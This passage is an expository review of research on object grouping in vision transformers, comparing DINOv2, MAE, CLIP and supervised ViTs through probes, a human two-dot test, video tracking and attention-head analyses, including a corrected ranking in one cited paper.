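Each row wₘ of W₁ measures one feature. The probe measures that feature in both patches and multiplies the results. An attention head does something similar when it compares a query with a key, so it could use information stored in this form.

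Multiplying the two patches' feature values lets a probe make distinctions that a linear probe can't. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on every patch of a dog and −1 on every patch of lawn. The product is 1 for two dog patches or two lawn patches and −1 for a mixed pair, so a threshold at 0 sorts all the pairs correctly. A linear probe adds the two values instead, which gives 2 for two dog patches, −2 for two lawn patches and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold can separate the mixed pairs from the others.

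Li and colleagues found that in DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe performed clearly better than the linear one from the middle layers onwards. A restricted quadratic probe, which multiplies only matching entries of the two tokens, performed better than the linear probe but worse than the full quadratic one. The information is therefore spread over combinations of entries rather than confined to a few.

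The quadratic probe also beat a class-based probe, which predicts class distributions p and q for two patches and uses their dot product p·q as the score. If both patches are 90 per cent "dog" and 10 per cent "chair", the score is 0.82, whether they come from one dog or from two. The class-based probe's lower accuracy suggests that the tokens contain information more specific than class. A probe that first assigned each patch to an individual object also did worse than the quadratic probe, but its task was harder because the numbering of objects, such as which dog is number 1 and which is number 2, is arbitrary.

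The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators outlined many objects. Each photograph had 1,369 patches. For training, Li and colleagues drew 64 of these at random, which gave 2,016 pairs. Most pairs in the collection come from different objects, so always predicting "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time.

| Network | Best accuracy (%) | Gain over 72.6 (points) | Depth of best layer (%) |
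|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 100 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 11.6 | 39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 10.3 | 65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 3.7 | 13 |

The probe removes 64 per cent of the baseline's errors in DINOv2-Large, 42 per cent in the supervised network, 38 per cent in CLIP and 14 per cent in MAE. The supervised network therefore has a good deal of object information, most of it well before the last layer, as one would expect if training on labels degrades only the late layers. MAE has the same architecture as the supervised network and trains without labels, but its gain is less than a third as large.

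### The corrected ranking

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, had the opposite ranking of MAE and the supervised network. Its abstract listed MAE among the models with reliable object information and described supervised models as markedly weaker. Li and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026. The same three results appear in both versions, attached to different networks:

| Best accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (%) | First version | Corrected version |
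|---|---|---|---|
| 84.2 | 39 | CLIP | Supervised |
| 82.9 | 65 | MAE | CLIP |
| 76.3 | 13 | Supervised | MAE |

The revision seems to correct a labelling mistake rather than report new measurements, although the record of the revision doesn't give a reason. The NeurIPS proceedings have the corrected ranking, but the abstract on the paper's NeurIPS web page still has the old one.

Li and colleagues changed their explanation when the ranking changed. In the first version, they argued that ImageNet labels identify only the dominant object and so reward classification rather than grouping, while MAE training requires inferring which object a hidden patch belongs to. In the corrected version, they argued that class labels still provide useful signals about object identity. Both arguments are reasonable, yet they support different rankings, so such arguments deserve little weight without an experiment.

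### Telling identical objects apart

A high average accuracy doesn't prove that a network separates individual objects. The earlier photograph, with 5 patches of one dog, 3 of another and 8 of lawn, has 120 pairs of patches. Always predicting "different" gets 65.8 per cent of them right. A probe that merges the two dogs makes only 15 mistakes and scores 87.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars, and in the later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. The proceedings version adds a photograph of overlapping deer. At layer 18 of 24, the probe told the deer apart and joined two disconnected regions of the same animal.

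These pictures are the best evidence so far that a ViT can represent separate objects of the same kind, which would be unexpected if the maps marked only the main subject. But the evidence comes from a trained probe on patch tokens in the middle of the network, and the class token's attention may never separate the deer. There are also only a few pictures, all from DINOv2.

A network can tell identical objects apart only by their positions. Without position vectors, two identical patches have the same query, key and value, so attention gives them the same output and they remain identical in every later layer. Li and colleagues found that a patch's coordinates became much harder to decode at layer 21 of DINOv2-Large. They suggest that DINO's loss encourages this because it rewards the same output wherever an object appears in the crop. If they are right, DINO training, which is known for producing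 object masks, also pushes the last layers to merge objects of the same class.

### Good masks, weak pairs

The models' probe scores don't match the quality of their attention masks. MAE's class-token masks are about as good as DINO's in Walmer and colleagues' comparison, but MAE has the lowest probe score on pairs. The supervised network has a fairly high score on pairs despite its poor last-layer masks.

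For the supervised network, most of the conflict disappears when results from similar depths are compared. The probe does best at 39 per cent of the network's depth, and masks from the middle layers of supervised ViTs are also good. Both results suggest that object information is easier to find in the middle layers than in later ones.

MAE's result needs another explanation, and the two tests require different things. A mask needs only one division, between the object and everything else. Suppose a photograph has four objects of four patches each, which gives 24 pairs from the same object and 96 from different ones. A network that separates one object from everything else can get a perfect mask score for that object. But if its tokens don't distinguish the other three objects from each other, they can't be used to separate 48 of the 96 different-object pairs. Labelling pairs by this division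 alone would give an accuracy of 60 per cent, below the 80 per cent for always predicting "different". ADE20K's crowded scenes may expose this weakness far more than photographs with one main subject.

It is also possible that MAE's 3.7 points have little to do with objects. Neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, so a rule based only on distance should beat the baseline too. MAE's best layer is at 13 per cent of the depth, where the tokens have had little processing since the network added their position vectors.

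### The two-dot test

MAE does better in a second experiment. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether both dots were on the same object. One dot was always on an object in the centre, and a second object overlapped it. The students were right about 90 per cent of the time.

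The researchers then gave the networks the same task. For each network, they trained a two-layer classifier on the last-layer tokens at the two dots, using about 30,000 examples that were not in the experiment. They then tested it on the experiment's 1,020 combinations of photograph and dots. Half of these had both dots on the same object, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. All the networks in the table are ViT-B models.

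| Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 |
| MAE | 80.7 |
| DINO | 76.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 72.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet only | 70.6 |

MAE leads the supervised networks by 8 to 10 points in the results of Adeli and colleagues, but trails by 7.9 points in the corrected results of Li and colleagues. The results conflict partly because Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, and the supervised network's best patch tokens are in an earlier layer.

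But the choice of layer can't explain why MAE does so well. The same-object probe barely beat its baseline in any layer of MAE, while the two-dot classifier beat guessing by 30.7 points in the last layer. Adeli and colleagues matched the distances between dots in the "same" and "different" conditions, so distance can't account for this. Perhaps MAE stores object information in a form that a two-layer network can extract but a single product of features can't. The networks also differ in size, and separating two overlapping objects is a different task from sorting random pairs from a crowded scene.

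The two-dot ranking agrees with the first version of the probe results, which Li and colleagues corrected. The correction may well be right, but MAE's score is now the least certain number in the dispute. Running both classifiers on every layer of the same MAE and supervised networks would settle the question with fairly little effort.

### Is DINOv2 a fair stand-in for DINO?

The probe study has no score for the original DINO, whose attention maps began the discussion. In the two-dot test, DINO scores 5.9 points above the supervised network trained on the same ImageNet photographs and 12.5 points below DINOv2. Most of DINOv2's lead over supervised training therefore seems to come from the ways it differs from DINO, which include far more training images and a loss on individual patches.

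The loss on patches is a likely reason, because it requires DINOv2's last-layer patch tokens to stay informative, while DINO's loss depends only on the class token. So the probe's 6.0-point gap between DINOv2-Large and the supervised ViT-L is a poor estimate of the effect of removing labels alone.

Model size and the amount of training data explain less of the difference. DINOv2-Small has about 21 million parameters and scores higher on the probe than the much larger supervised ViT-L, though it was trained partly to imitate the largest DINOv2 model. CLIP was trained on 400 million images but scores slightly below the supervised network. In the two-dot test, adding ImageNet-21k to supervised training raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

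A more serious worry is that the probes learn from human outlines. A probe could find colour, texture and position in the tokens and learn from the outlines how to combine them into objects, even if the network never does. MAE's low score is some evidence against this. It was obtained with the same probe, outlines and architecture, so the outlines alone don't produce a high score.

Adeli and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't need a trained classifier. They calculated the cosine similarity between the token at the central dot and every other patch, then checked whether patches on the same object were more similar to it than patches elsewhere. The DINO-trained models again scored highest, followed by MAE and then the supervised ViTs. This supports the claim that self-supervised networks group patches more clearly in the last layer, but it doesn't test the supervised networks at the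 layer where their object information is strongest.

For supervised networks, class knowledge could also produce a high probe score. Different objects in a scene usually belong to different classes, and a network trained on labels should be good at telling classes apart. The comparison with class-based probes and the images of cars and deer concern only DINOv2-Large, so the supervised network's 11.6 points could come mostly from distinguishing a bed from a lamp, with no ability to distinguish one lamp from another.

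### Following objects through video

Video tracking compares patch tokens without a trained probe. Caron and colleagues ran this test on DAVIS 2017, a set of short videos with the objects outlined in every frame. The algorithm carries the first frame's outlines forward by giving each patch the object labels of the most similar patches in earlier frames, weighting closer matches more heavily.

A supervised ViT-S/8 scored 66.0 and DINO scored 69.9 on the average of two measures, the Jaccard index of the masks and the accuracy of their contours. The Jaccard scores were 63.9 and 66.6, so the contour scores must have been about 68 and 73. DINO's advantage is thus nearly twice as large for contour accuracy as for the Jaccard index.

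Even so, the gap is small compared with the 21.0 points between the same two networks' attention masks. Patch size matters more here than training does. Moving DINO from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raised its Jaccard score by 6.4 points, while replacing supervised training with DINO raised the score by 2.7. Comparing last layers probably exaggerates the gap if supervised ViTs track best from a middle layer, as Walmer and colleagues found.

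But a small gap here doesn't mean that the two networks group patches into objects almost equally well, because the first frame's outlines already supply the grouping. The algorithm can follow a dog's ear as long as the ear's token resembles the token of the same ear a moment earlier, even if it doesn't resemble the tail's token.

MAE also scores lower than DINO on tracking, even with a larger network. This result fits MAE's low probe score better than the two-dot result does, though tracking measures a different ability.

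### Queries, keys and values

Most methods that find objects by comparing patches use only the last layer's keys. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, asked whether the queries, the values and the earlier layers contain object information too. For each head, they compared all patches with each other three times, once for each kind of vector:

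A = softmax(RRᵀ/τ)

The rows of R are the queries, keys or values, scaled to length 1, and the softmax runs over each row of the result. With τ = 60, the softmax barely sharpens the differences within a row. The largest possible ratio between two weights in a row is e^(2/60), or about 1.03, so the maps are close to plain cosine similarities.

They averaged the three maps for each head, sorted the heads into five clusters, and kept the cluster with the most last-layer heads. They then used these heads in place of the usual keys in TokenCut, which links similar patches, divides the network of links into two groups, and draws a box around the group that appears to be the object. They scored the boxes using CorLoc.

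| Network | Vectors used | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Keys, last layer | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2 | Selected heads, all layers | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3 | Keys, last layer | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3 | Selected heads, last layer | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3 | Selected heads, all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Selecting heads within DINOv3's last layer adds 1.5 points on VOC 2007, and including the other layers adds a further 3.3, so earlier layers evidently contain something useful that the last layer's keys lack. When Rawlekar and colleagues chose heads using only one kind of vector, keys worked best, then values, then queries. The average of all three worked better than any one alone.

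The baselines are very low, however. LOST reaches 61.9 on VOC 2007 with the original DINO, about twice the best score in the table. The evaluation in *DINOv3* also uses TokenCut, but applies it to the network's output patch tokens and tunes the similarity threshold for each model. Some of the gain from selecting heads might disappear against a baseline tuned this way.

Whether object information is distributed also depends on the model. In a 24-layer network, Rawlekar and colleagues counted 16 strongly active object heads, all in the last three layers (ten in the last, five in the second-to-last and one in the third-to-last). Their selection rule favours this pattern, however, because it defines the object cluster as the one with the most last-layer heads.

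The study repeated the analysis on an MAE ViT-B/16. Its query, key and value maps partly separated the foreground, but they were noisier than DINO's, with blurred boundaries and a lot of background included. This judgement is based on images of the maps, without a CorLoc score. The maps are consistent with a network that separates figure from ground but only vaguely divides the scene into objects, which is one possible explanation for MAE's good masks but weak pairs. The study included no networks trained on labels or captions, so it can't show whether their queries, keys and values have the same structure.

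### Presence, computation and use

Saying that networks share object information can mean that they contain the same information, compute it in the same way, or use it in the same way. Most of the evidence is about whether they contain the same information.

Even there, networks with similar scores may encode different information. The supervised network's probe is wrong on 15.8 per cent of pairs and CLIP's on 17.1 per cent. If the errors never coincided, the two probes would agree on only 67 per cent of pairs. One network might group by class and the other by texture or position. Comparing the probes' errors pair by pair would show how much the networks have in common, and would require only the existing networks and probes.

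An experiment by Adeli and colleagues gives causal evidence about whether supervised networks contain object information. They retrained only the last layer of four label-trained models, two of them ViTs, on ImageNet classification and a loss that made the similarities between patches match those in DINOv3. This loss is much like the Gram anchoring used to train DINOv3. Accuracy on the two-dot test rose by roughly 8 to 18 points, with larger gains in the ViTs.

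One layer can do some grouping itself, but only with the information it receives, so the eleven earlier layers must have supplied much of what was needed, in a form that the original last layer didn't preserve as similarity between patches. As a control, Adeli and colleagues made the class token, which summarizes the whole image, match DINOv3's instead. This didn't improve grouping. The ViTs' match with human reaction times stayed at about 0.59, on a scale where 1 is the most the data allow, while matching patch similarities raised it to 0.70 and 0.72.

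There is much less evidence about how networks compute the information. In DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues compared the same-object scores in one layer with the attention between patches in the next. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores account for at most 4 per cent of the variation in attention. The figures come from a single test image, and a correlation doesn't show that the scores guide attention.

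The form of the object information changes even within one network. A probe reached 89.0 per cent accuracy in layer 15 of DINOv2-Large, and another reached 90.1 per cent in layer 18. Accuracy fell to 83.3 per cent when Li and colleagues compared a token from layer 15 with one from layer 18, using each layer's own matrix. High scores in both DINOv2 and a supervised ViT therefore do not show that the two compute objects in the same way. The only thing the two must have in common is that they need position vectors to separate identical patches, which follows from the architecture.

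There is some causal evidence about whether models use this object information, but only for DINOv2. At layer 18, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch token that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then trained new segmentation classifiers on the altered tokens and measured DINO's loss.

| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic accuracy (%) | Instance accuracy (%) | DINO loss |
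|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |

Semantic segmentation gives each patch a class, while instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class. Shuffling lowers instance accuracy more than semantic accuracy, by 7.0 points compared with 4.9, as expected if the probe has found information about individual objects. The reverse experiment replaced each patch's part with the average over its true object. Instance accuracy rose from 35.14 to 37.02 per cent, but semantic accuracy fell slightly, to 43.59. The gain isn't surprising, since the averages used the annotators' outlines.

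The 9 per cent rise in DINO's loss is more interesting, because measuring it requires no segmentation labels. It suggests that DINOv2 uses this part of its tokens for the task it was trained on. But shuffling also scrambles any colour, class or position information stored in the same directions, and shuffling an equally large part chosen at random might raise the loss by a similar amount. Li and colleagues say that this evidence doesn't establish a causal link to performance on other tasks.

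Supervised networks may rely less on grouping, at least in their final layers. When Adeli and colleagues used an extra loss to improve the patch similarities in the last layer of their supervised ViTs, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77 and 78 per cent, the same as after retraining without that loss. The middle layers could be different, because the supervised network's object information is easiest to find there. Shuffling that information in the middle layers and measuring classification accuracy would be the closest equivalent to the DINOv2 experiment.
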